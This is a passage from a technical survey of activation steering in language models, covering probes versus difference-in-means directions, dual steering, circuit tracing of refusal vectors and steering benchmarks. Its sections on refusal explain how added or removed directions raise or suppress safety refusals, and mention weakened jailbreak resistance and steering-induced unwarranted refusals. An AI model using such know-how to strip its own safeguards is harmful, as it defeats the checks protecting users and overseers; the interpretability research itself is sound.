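"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested its theory on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts. For all but one, the relation between a thing and its parts, the concept's word pairs lined up with its direction much better than random pairs did. A direction computed from French and Spanish word pairs also distinguished French Wikipedia text from Spanish. Adding the steering direction for gender after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and moved "king" out of the top five, but hardly changed the odds of "King" against "king".

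These experiments do little to show that C is the right matrix. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the perpendicular directions turn up practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar criticism, that rescaling by the covariance can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular. The steering test is also weak evidence, because at the last layer a push s changes the log-odds of "King" against "king" by exactly s·(u(King) − u(king)), which is the same inner product again. The distinction between r and s doesn't depend on these experiments, because it follows from the algebra of the final matrix.

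The proofs also cover only the last layer, and Lee and colleagues warn against citing them for the middle layers, where most steering happens. Each member of a pair must be a single token. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) removes that requirement by estimating concept directions from differences between activations.

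### Turning a probe into a push

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, start from a probe with weights θ instead of word pairs. They object that adding a probe to an activation confuses a scoring rule with a change of position. Their method, dual steering, first translates the activation into the average word vector under the model's current predictions:

φ(a) = Σ P(y|a) u(y), summed over all tokens y

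It adds the probe there, and then looks for the activation a* that gives the new average:

φ(a*) = φ(a) + tθ

To derive the equation above, suppose we want the probe's score θ·a* to reach some value c while the model's predictions change as little as possible, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The gradient of KL(P(·|a) ‖ P(·|a*)) with respect to a* is φ(a*) − φ(a). At the point that minimises the divergence under this constraint, the gradient must be a multiple of θ, which gives the equation.

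For example, suppose only three words can follow "He is my", and their vectors are (−1, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (1, 1) for "friend". The activation starts at (0, 0), and the probe for gender points along (1, 0).

| Activation | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering, (0, 0) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After adding the probe, (1, 0) | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| After dual steering, (1, −0.57) | 8% | 59% | 33% |

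Both pushes make "mother" about 7.4 times as likely as "father". Adding the probe also makes "friend" more likely, because its vector overlaps with the probe's, while dual steering takes probability only from "father". The causal inner product doesn't prevent this side effect here, because "friend" belongs to no pair. Park, Nief and colleagues point out more generally that fixing some log-odds doesn't determine the probabilities, since other words can take some of the probability.

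The second part of their theorem assumes that the concept affects only how each pair of words divides its probability, in the same proportion for every pair. Dual steering then also minimises off-target change, measured as the KL divergence in the total probability of each pair and the probability of each neutral word. The theorem requires a probe that gives the right probability for every possible activation, which no trained probe does far from its training data. It also covers only activations that feed straight into a softmax, such as a language model's last layer or the output of an image-and-text matching model.

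In practice, the method takes many small steps, each solving

Cov(u|a) Δa = εθ

where Cov(u|a) is the covariance of the word vectors weighted by the model's current predictions. This is the earlier formula s = C⁻¹r with a different covariance matrix. If "father" and "uncle" have nearly all the probability, the matrix contains almost no variation between male and female words and the equation may have no solution. Park, Nief and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix, which makes their algorithm an approximation to the theorem. A very large multiple would turn it back into simply adding the probe.

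Dual steering was tested on Gemma 3 4B and on MetaCLIP 2, an image-and-text model. For the same probability of the target concept, it disturbed off-target predictions less than plain addition on all three measures. In one example, a prompt about what something costs taxpayers ended in "to build and". Plain addition of a probe for third-person verbs gave much of the next-word probability to "to", while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains". Plain addition worked well for several concepts when the vector was a difference in mean activations. That fits the theory, since a difference between two activations is already a change of position and needs less conversion.

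### Along the path from a probe to the difference in means

Nobody has a comparable theorem for the middle layers, so the question there is experimental. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a continuous range of directions:

v = (Σ + kI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the covariance within the classes, I is the identity matrix and k is a number they vary, expressed as a multiple of the average variance within the classes. A small k gives a direction like the ideal probe's, and a large k gives the difference in means. In the earlier two-dimensional example, increasing k moves the direction from (0.5, 4) towards (2, 1).

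They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, with truthfulness data from TruthfulQA and sentiment data from Yelp reviews. They scored how well each direction reads a concept by how often a positive example gets a higher value than a negative one, where 50% is chance. For steering towards truth, they measured how much the log-probability gap between the true answer and the most likely false one changed. For sentiment, they measured the log-odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was". They set the steering strength for each direction so that all of them caused the same average change in next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences. This avoids the problem of unequal vector lengths, which made Im and Li's comparison hard to interpret.

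The ranges in this table are the values of k that are indistinguishable from the best one given the data. The last two columns give the steering effect at k = 1 as a share of the effect of the difference in means.

| Concept and model | Best k for reading | Best k for steering | Effect at k = 1 | Effect at k = 1, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 1–3 | 316 | 21% | 29% |
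| Truthfulness, Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3 | 32 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3 | 32 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 100% | 54% |

In all six cases, the best directions for steering are closer to the difference in means than the best directions for reading are. This also held in all six when the probe read the same kind of text that the researchers steered, and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

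Across the six cases, good probes don't always steer badly, and the difference in means isn't always the best steering direction. The best truthfulness probes steered weakly, but the best sentiment probes steered 99–111% as strongly as the difference in means. For sentiment, a direction partway along the path beat the difference in means by 27–56% on new data. Much of that advantage arose because the probe's input was up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only 24 words and a closing phrase. Matching the texts removed the advantage in Llama and Gemma and reduced it to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, matching the texts had the opposite effect. The direction at k = 1 then beat the difference in means by 30%, mainly because the difference in means had lost two-thirds of its effect.

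Sadeghi and Becker explain the general pattern by reversing the formula for the ideal probe θ:

Σθ = μ₊ − μ₋

The probe is a filter, and the difference in means is the pattern it filters for. If a push changes behaviour only through its component along that pattern, a direction's steering effect should depend on its cosine with the difference in means and on how large a push the side-effect limit allows. The predicted and measured curves had similar shapes, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. For truthfulness in Llama, the predicted effects at k = 1, 10 and 100 were 38%, 74% and 96% of the full effect, and the measured effects were 21%, 74% and 100%. In Gemma the prediction was much too low (53% against a measured 107% at k = 10), so other components of the push must matter there.

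They also moved directions from one model to another using linear maps fitted on neutral text. A steering vector is a change of position in activation space, so the map from model A to model B applies to it directly. A probe scores positions, so moving it from A to B takes the transpose of the map from B to A. In all twelve transfers, the moved probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance accuracy of the receiving model's own probe. The moved difference-in-means vector kept 44–93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. In eleven of the twelve transfers, this was a smaller share than the probe kept. Nine transfers were inconclusive by the criteria set in advance. The maps also fitted the concept texts poorly, which may have hurt the steering vectors more than the probes.

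### Detecting invented entities

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe perfectly separated invented entities from real ones, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented ones.

They then compared a detection direction with an intervention direction, computing both from the final matrix rather than from the probe. The detection direction was the average row for cautious first words such as "Unfortunately" minus the average for confident ones such as "Paris". The intervention direction was the average for words like "cannot" minus the average for words like "Yes". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12 in Gemma 2 2B and between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models, where unrelated directions would give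 about 0.02. Part of this small positive cosine may come from shared words, since "I" is on the positive side of both directions and "The" is on the negative side of both.

The difference in mean activations between invented and real entities detected invented entities perfectly, but it was nearly orthogonal to the intervention direction (cosine −0.06), and adding it made the model refuse less often. An SAE feature that was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones had no effect on refusals, even when the researchers amplified it by a factor of 50.

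Galeone and colleagues then rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards the intervention direction. On 30 questions with subtle inventions, such as a fictitious treaty, the refusal rate rose from 13% without steering to 60% with the rotated direction, with one wrongful refusal on 55 real questions. They didn't test the unrotated direction on those 30 questions. In a smaller trial with 20 easier inventions, the model refused 60% without steering, 85% with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one. The last two results differ by one question, which is too little to show that the rotation helped.

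The researchers found one behaviour that a single direction both revealed and changed. Gemma puts JSON, a data format, inside a code block unless told otherwise. Subtracting the row for the code-block marker from the row for an opening brace gave a direction that separated bare JSON from JSON in a code block, and adding that direction removed the code block every time. Even for this behaviour, a direction computed from activations was nearly perpendicular to the one that worked. The researchers conclude that the cosine can't predict whether a behaviour is steerable. Results from Llama 3.2 1B support this, because it had the highest cosine of the four, at only 0.20, and refused every question about an invented entity without any steering.

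### The best layer for each job

The same question arises for layers, because developers often steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this with emotions in three models that accept text, sound and images:

| Model | Layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 |
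| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

Steering towards joy at layer 27, Qwen's last layer (numbering starts at 0), raised a classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Steering at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, and steering at four middle layers together raised it by 0.55. The study's headline figure, a 26-fold gap, compares those four layers with layer 27 alone. The gap between layer 18 and layer 27 is about sevenfold.

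Reading and steering also disagree less than the distance between their peaks suggests. Qwen's probe had already reached 95% of its best accuracy at layer 20, where steering peaked, so a developer who took the first layer with a good probe would have chosen well. Reading accuracy and steering effect were correlated in all three models, at 0.36 to 0.55. MiniCPM's order is reversed, but steering it towards joy at four layers had no clear effect, so its peak at layer 19 may not mean much.

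Wang and colleagues explain the gap by when the emotion word emerges in Qwen. It first entered the 50 most likely tokens at about layer 23. If steering is applied before then, later layers can still turn it into different wording, but at the last layer it is too late. Their formula for this idea combines probe accuracy with the number of layers remaining. It located the steering peak exactly in Qwen, but was off by one layer in Phi-4 and nine in MiniCPM.

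Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that the best layer also depends on what the researchers measure. In Llama, steering with the difference in means for truthfulness changed the answer gap by 0.46 at layer 10 but by only 0.01 at layer 28, although probes detected truthfulness about equally well at both. For sentiment, steering at layer 28 worked as well as at any other layer. The sentiment test measures only the next word, which steering at a late layer can change directly.

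### Predicting which instruction wins

A developer's system prompt and a user's message can contain conflicting instructions, such as one to answer in JSON and one to answer in plain prose. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on such conflicts. The model followed the system prompt only 10% of the time. The researchers recorded the activation just before each answer and labelled it by which instruction the model then followed.

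A probe that multiplies the difference in means by the inverse covariance predicted the winner with 97% accuracy, weighting both outcomes equally. Logistic regression reached 92%, and the difference in means alone reached 81%. Predictions based only on the type of conflict and the wording of the prompts reached 80%, so the difference in means added almost nothing.

For steering, they used four kinds of conflict, layer 12 and 768 answers per setting, and excluded broken text from the score:

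| Direction added | System prompt followed |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Inverse-covariance probe | 16% |
| One logistic probe, trained on one kind of conflict | 11–26% |
| Average of the four logistic probes | 53% |

The single probes were applied at a strength of 5 and the average at 7, but the average still reached 40% at a strength of 5. The direction that separated the outcomes best therefore steered worse than all the others except some of the single probes. The direction that steered best was also made from probes. A likely reason for the difference is that a probe trained on all the conflicts together can use clues about the kind of conflict, which a probe trained on only one kind can't. Averaging four of these single probes keeps what they have in common. Balp-Straffon and colleagues didn't steer with the difference in means, which would have been the most informative comparison for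 Sadeghi and Becker's explanation.

### Two objects or two geometries?

These results have two possible explanations. Reading may find what predicts a concept, while steering finds what the later layers respond to. Alternatively, both may find the same thing but measure it differently, in which case a known transformation should turn one direction into the other.

The steepest way to raise a score depends on how we measure the size of a push. With ordinary length, the steepest push is the gradient g. If we define the squared size of a push v as v·Kv for some matrix K, the steepest push is K⁻¹g. Measuring size by the change in the model's predictions gives K = Cov(u|a), and the steepest pushes are then the small steps of dual steering. Measuring size against the ordinary variation within each class gives K = Σ⁻¹. The ideal probe's score has gradient θ, so its steepest push is then Σθ, the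 difference in means.

The second way of measuring distance fixes a weakness in Zhao and colleagues' barrier-function account, where the difference in means usually didn't follow the gradient of the log-density ratio. Under this measure, the difference in means is the direction that increases the ratio fastest, provided both classes have the same covariance.

But the transformation has to be fixed in advance. For any two directions less than 90 degrees apart, some valid K turns one into the other, so finding a K afterwards proves nothing. The covariance matrices above come from theory rather than from the steering results, but the three of them (over the vocabulary, the predicted words and the activations) can differ.

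The geometric reading explains why the best steering directions in Sadeghi and Becker's tests lay towards the difference in means, and why probes and steering vectors need different maps to move between models. It also explains why a small cosine between two directions is poor evidence that they reflect different underlying objects. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.02 between the difference in means and the inverse-covariance probe, although the two formulas use the same averages and differ only by the covariance matrix.

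The choice of ruler can't explain Galeone and colleagues' result, in which the transformed direction, the difference in means, moved refusals the wrong way. The labels recorded whether an entity was real, but the behaviour was refusing to answer. Reading and steering therefore had different targets, and the Bayes condition under which a log-density ratio is also a score for behaviour didn't hold. The choice of ruler also can't explain the result at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni, because steering towards joy seems to need later layers and there are none after that one.

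Both readings therefore seem right about different cases. Geometry explains much of the gap between two directions computed from the same labelled activations, but the directions represent different things when the labels don't match the behaviour or the later layers can't act on the push. None of the experiments included a vector trained on outputs, so they don't show how either kind of direction relates to output optimisation. In the last-layer theory, the gradient of the log-odds of "queen" against "king" is the read direction r, so the theory predicts that an optimiser limited only by the length of its push would find r. An optimiser penalised for changing the model's other predictions would find something close to the transformed direction.

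## Do vectors from different families act through the same parts of the model?

The angle between two steering vectors is a poor guide to whether they work in the same way. The directions for reading and steering a concept can be almost perpendicular even when a simple formula converts one into the other. A more direct test is to trace each vector's effect through the later layers and see which components carry it to the output.

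In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared a difference-in-means vector for refusal with two optimised vectors, so their study bears directly on whether input reading and output optimisation share a mechanism.

### Tracing a push

Cheng and colleagues treat the model as a graph. Each edge connects an attention head or feed-forward block to a later one, or to the final output, through the residual stream. A circuit is a set of edges from the steered layer to the output that is enough to produce a behaviour.

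To find one, they run the model on the same text with and without the vector. At each token of the answer, they take the logit of the token the steered model prefers and subtract the logit of the token the unsteered model prefers. Activation patching starts from the unsteered run, replaces what one edge carries with its value from the steered run, and measures how far this difference rises. Repeating that for every edge would take too long, so they estimate the result with attribution patching:

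edge score ≈ (u* − u) · g

Here u and u* are the outputs at the start of the edge without and with steering, and g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the input at the far end, averaged over ten steering strengths. Suppose steering changes a head's output by (2, 0) and g is (0.3, 5). The edge then scores 2 × 0.3 + 0 × 5 = 0.6. The later block is very sensitive to the second number, but steering didn't change that number.

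They keep the highest-scoring edges and test them with a real intervention, steering the model while holding every other edge at its unsteered value. Faithfulness is the fraction of the steering effect that survives. If the logit difference is −4 without steering, 6 with steering and 4.5 with only the circuit active, faithfulness is 8.5/10, or 85%. That is the threshold they chose, and the difference-in-means vector reached it with about a tenth of the edges:

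| Model | Edges from the steered layer on | Edges needed for 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 (10%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 (11%) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 (8%) |

The edges outside the circuit recovered almost none of the effect on their own.

### Three vectors, one circuit

For Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues also trained one vector to make the wanted answers more likely and another with a one-directional form of RePS, the preference method described earlier. All three vectors act at the same layer. Their pairwise cosines were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet any two of their circuits shared roughly 90% or more of the smaller circuit's edges. Two random circuits, each containing a tenth of all edges, would share about 10% of their edges.

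The circuits were also interchangeable. When the researchers steered with one vector but left only another vector's circuit active, most of the effect remained. When they left only a random circuit twice the size active, less than 10% of the effect remained.

Two steering vectors can have a low cosine similarity and still act through the same circuit. For example, the vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.1. If the later layers respond only to the first number, the two vectors have identical effects and identical circuits, because they differ only in the other two numbers.

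Two features of the design weaken the comparison. Some of the answers used to train the optimised vectors came from the model while the difference-in-means vector was steering it, so the optimised vectors were partly trained to reproduce that vector's effects. The control circuits were also random, which rules out that any fifth of the edges would be enough, but a few edges might still carry almost every behaviour. Including a vector for an unrelated behaviour, such as writing in verse, would have tested this.

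### Values and attention scores

An attention head computes scores, which set how much it takes from each position, and values, which are what it takes. Cheng and colleagues blocked different parts of the steering effect in turn. These are the average losses in steering success over three models, for both inducing and reducing refusal with the difference-in-means vector:

| What the researchers blocked | Loss, in percentage points |
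|---|---|
| All changes to attention scores | 8.8 |
| All changes to values | 64.0 |
| The vector's direct contribution to values | 47.0 |
| The vector's direct contribution to feed-forward blocks | 45.2 |

Some of this follows from adding the same vector at every position. Suppose a head puts weights wⱼ on the positions, with the weights summing to 1, and passes what it takes through a matrix W. Leaving normalisation aside, its steered output is

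Σⱼ wⱼW(aⱼ + v) = Σⱼ wⱼWaⱼ + Wv

The head contributes Wv wherever it attends. The vector also affects the attention scores, which compare a query from the current position with a key from each other position. Through the keys, it raises every position's score by the same amount, which the softmax cancels, so it can redirect attention only through the query. The same would be true of a random vector, so the values matter partly because of how developers apply steering vectors, whichever family the vector comes from.

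Multiplying Wv by the model's final matrix shows which tokens a head promotes. In Gemma, the likelihood-trained vector's own top tokens were unrelated to refusal, but one head in layer 16 turned it into words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding". The same head produced similar words for the difference-in-means and preference vectors. The vectors' effects differed at a head in layer 25, which promoted words about harm for those two vectors but not for the likelihood-trained one.

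Attention scores may matter more for other kinds of steering. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports that steering a model's queries works by redirecting attention, which can pull attention away from tokens that other tasks need. Bao and colleagues found that vectors trained to act at every position greatly changed Gemma 2 2B's attention patterns. This is consistent with the freezing experiment, because a vector can change attention even if its effect on behaviour doesn't depend on that change. The changes in attention might explain some of the damage such vectors do to arithmetic, though neither study tests this.

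Cheng and colleagues also looked for individual entries that the three vectors share. They set each entry to zero if its average gradient fell below a threshold. Most of the steering effect survived with about 85% of the entries removed in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. The remaining entries overlapped across the three vectors more than chance would predict, and the researchers infer that the methods converge on a shared subspace. But the gradient depends mainly on the later layers and much less on the vector, so the same rule would probably keep many of the same entries in a random vector, which makes the overlap weaker evidence of convergence than the circuit swaps.

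### Many vectors with one effect

If most of a steering vector has no effect on the later layers, many different vectors should be able to produce the same behaviour. In 2024, a researcher found more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that each made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat write code. The researcher started with one of Mack and Turner's unsupervised steering vectors, added at layer 8, and required each new vector to produce similar activations at layer 16 and be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

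The new vectors needed a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. When the researcher shortened some of them to 7, they no longer made the model produce code. This suggests that each might contain a small amount of a single effective direction d, plus a large component that has no effect on the model.

Geometry limits how much that explanation can account for. The squared cosines between d and any set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 such vectors can have a typical cosine with d of no more than 0.035. At length 20, a vector with that cosine has a component of about 0.7 along d. A random vector of the same length in this model's 2,048-dimensional activation space typically has a component of 0.44 along any given direction. About one random vector in twenty would therefore have as large a component along d as the coding vectors do, and should also make the model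 write code. That seems unlikely, so the model probably responds to several directions or to nonlinear combinations of them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the general argument formally. A small push αv changes the logits by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and no test of the model's outputs can show which is the "real" vector. The argument is correct, but J changes with the prompt, so Jv₀ = 0 has to hold on every prompt. They don't show that such directions exist in real models. They estimate how many there are from how little the activations vary, which is a different property, because a component of the activation can stay constant on all ordinary text and still strongly affect the later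 layers when a push changes it.

Their experiments support a weaker conclusion. Adding a random perpendicular vector to a difference-in-means vector hardly changed classifiers' ratings of traits such as formality and politeness. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5 3B. But in a separate test, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the original moved the logits 54–84% as far as steering itself had in Llama, and 85–105% as far in Qwen. The classifiers were therefore giving similar scores to models that were doing different things. Similar ratings could also mean that neither vector had much effect, which may be why two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 scored about the same on sentiment.

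Alternative vectors sometimes perform worse than the original. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of vectors trained to improve reasoning, reports that neither of two vectors trained to be perpendicular to the original at layers 14 and 15 performed as well.

Some methods reproduce the same vector more reliably than others. Braun found that for most of 36 datasets, a difference in means computed from 100 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one computed from 500. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found low cosine similarities between vectors trained for the same task from different random seeds, and between those vectors and a difference in means. A dataset has only one difference in means, but an optimiser can stop at any of several good solutions. A stable difference in means is therefore not evidence that only one direction can produce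 the behaviour.

SAEs have a version of this problem too. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that two SAE training runs on the same data can produce closely matching decoder columns and still differ in which features are active.

### Optimal edits in random places

Whether a behaviour can be steered from only one place in the model is a separate question from whether only one direction steers it. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated Li and colleagues' truthfulness experiment on Alpaca-7B, choosing the 16 of 1,024 attention heads whose probes were most accurate. Adding difference-in-means vectors at these heads worked much better than adding them at random heads, which seemed to show that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

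Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find at each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. The trained edit worked about as well at the chosen heads as fine-tuning across the whole model, and it often worked just as well at 16 random heads. They also tried 24 heads one at a time. Five were each enough on their own, although none of the five had an accurate probe.

The original advantage of the probed heads thus came from using a weak edit. A successful edit shows that later layers can turn a change at that location into the behaviour, but not that the model stores the concept there. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues' circuit shows how the effect of an added steering vector passes through the model, but not whether the model uses those edges when it refuses without steering.

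### More than one direction for refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used output optimisation to look for further refusal directions. They trained each direction so that adding it caused refusal and removing it reduced refusal, with a penalty for changing answers to harmless requests. They found sets of perpendicular vectors that control refusal both individually and when mixed with no negative weights. The mixtures of each set form a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although some mixtures worked badly as the number of dimensions grew.

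Perpendicular directions were not independent. Removing a trained direction perpendicular to the difference in means still weakened the difference in means in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, in which removing one direction must leave the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer. They trained several directions to approximately meet this test. Each successive direction affected refusal less, but the effects partly added up, which they take as evidence of separate mechanisms.

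Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that a single direction controls refusals that come from safety training about as well as several do. Different ways of computing that direction gave comparable control. But when the model was instructed to refuse everything, directions for safety refusals had little effect, and even five directions computed from examples of general refusal failed to control the behaviour reliably. Results about one kind of refusal may therefore not apply to another, and Cheng and colleagues studied only refusals that come from safety training.

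Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The difference-in-means vectors for these kinds typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Steering with any of them increased both warranted and unwarranted refusals, and the choice of vector mainly affected the wording. Some vectors made the model mention that it isn't human, while others made it express confusion. At the strength reported for Gemma 2 9B, however, every vector made the model refuse at least 92% of requests, whether or not refusal was warranted, which leaves little room for differences in refusal rate to appear.

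Joad and colleagues also provide the closest evidence on unsupervised feature learning. For each kind of refusal, they averaged the decoder columns of ten SAE features, and steering with this average gave a similar trade-off. Some features recurred across many kinds of refusal, while others were specific to one or a few. The researchers chose the features by comparing how often each was active on refused and answered requests, so they used the same kind of labels as input reading. They compared behaviour and directions but didn't trace any circuits.

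### A shared principle or a shared bottleneck?

If the layers after the steered one contain only one route to refusal, any vector that causes refusal must use it, even one found by trying random vectors until something worked. All three vectors would then share a circuit because they all cause refusal, and the shared circuit would not be evidence about how they were found. The common response curves may also reflect the model more than the methods.

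If there are several routes, as Wollschläger and colleagues' results suggest, it is more surprising that all three vectors work through the same one. Input reading and output optimisation might both tend to find that route, but a simpler explanation is that the difference-in-means vector helped to produce the training answers. Wollschläger and colleagues also used that vector to generate their training answers, and still found directions that seem to act independently of it, so training on such answers doesn't always lead to a vector that uses the same route. However, nobody has traced the circuits of those directions, which might share edges despite passing the independence test.

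Vectors can also converge at the output without sharing a mechanism. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, vectors trained at different layers had similar effects on the final activation, with cosines of at least 0.75 for every layer except the last. The researchers nevertheless concluded that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms. Cheng and colleagues tested only one layer per model, so all three vectors passed through the same later layers, which makes convergence easier.

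The circuit study is therefore good evidence that an input-reading vector and two optimised vectors can share a mechanism, for one behaviour in two models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. It is weak evidence that the methods share an objective. Stronger evidence would come from training the optimised vectors on independently written answers, adding them at several layers, and comparing them with vectors for unrelated behaviours and with the circuit for unsteered refusal.

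None of the vectors in the circuit study came from an SAE, so the study can't show whether unsupervised feature learning belongs with the other two families. Cheng and colleagues point out that their method for calculating what each head does with a vector works for any vector in the residual stream, including an SAE feature. Researchers could therefore make the comparison with existing tools, but they would need an SAE feature chosen without reference to the other vectors.

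## Which family steers better, and does that tell us anything about a shared principle?

The circuit study left out SAEs, but several benchmarks have tested methods from all three families on the same tasks. If one family's methods consistently steered better under equal conditions, their directions might capture something that the others miss. But conditions are rarely equal, so the rankings mean little unless we know what each benchmark measured and held fixed.

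### Scoring a steered answer

A vector can make a model mention a bridge in every answer and also make every answer useless, so benchmarks measure what steering costs as well as what it achieves. The usual scheme comes from *AxBench*. Wu and colleagues had a language model rate each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), how well it relates to the user's instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

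3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5. Ratings of 2, 0 and 2 give 0, so a fluent paragraph about the bridge in reply to a question about tax earns nothing.

The ratings are rough. In a check by Yang and colleagues, five people each rated 30 steered answers. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.58 with the judge model's. Averaging over hundreds of concepts removes much of the random error, but not any consistent bias in the judge model's ratings.

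AxBench doesn't test whether the steered model can still do unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic. Later evaluations add standard exams for this.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features in Gemma 2. For each concept, they collected 72 answers that GPT-4o mini wrote to include the concept and 72 ordinary answers from the Gemma model. They tested two layers in each of two models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each steering method and concept, they chose the strength that worked best on five instructions and measured the result on five others.

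They also tested how well each method detects the concept in new passages, including some that use a related word in a different sense. The detection score is the probability that a passage with the concept gets a higher value than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. These are the averages over all four layers:

| Method | Family | Detection | Steering, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | – | 0.929 | 0.894 |
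| LoReFT | Output optimisation | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model and 20 concepts only) | – | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Output optimisation | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Input reading | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | Feature learning | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection score | Feature learning | 0.917 | 0.157 |
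| PCA on paired differences | Input reading | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA on positive examples | Input reading | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Probe | Input reading | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained on likelihood | Output optimisation | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The probe detects concepts as well as the difference in means does, but steers less than half as well. It also steers worse than the SAE features chosen by description, which are much poorer detectors. Using the labelled examples to pick an SAE feature that detects better raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. This fits the earlier evidence that the direction that best detects a concept is often a poor one for steering.

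The detection test may also be so easy that it doesn't distinguish the better methods. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so a direction could score well by responding to a concept's vocabulary.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

Prompting no longer leads on AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte tested a version of Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) that steers every layer and trains its interventions to match a prompt's effect on the activations. On the layer-20 concept sets, it scored 0.871 with the 2B model and 1.120 with the 9B model, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. The improvement came from expressing the concept more strongly, but the 2B model's answers also became noticeably less relevant.

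Yang and colleagues' suite, published in October 2026, tests the same two models for more side effects. The researchers measured eleven kinds of damage, including lower relevance, fluency and exam accuracy, more social bias and weaker resistance to jailbreaks. They then averaged the losses, each expressed as a share of its measure's range. The every-layer version of PSR raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with average losses of 11% and 12% respectively.

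No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage. To check that this didn't depend on weighting the eleven losses equally, the researchers drew a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of the draws for each model, no steering method both expressed the concept more strongly than prompting and did less damage. When the researchers concentrated the weights on a few losses, the figures fell to 89% and 92%.

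The next table gives changes relative to the unsteered model, for English instructions and 50 concepts. Each method used one strength for all concepts.

| Method | Concept gained, 9B | Relevance lost, 9B | Fluency lost, 9B | Overall gain, 9B | Overall gain, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSR, every layer | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| LoReFT, four layers | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
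| RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Probe | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Vector trained on likelihood | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
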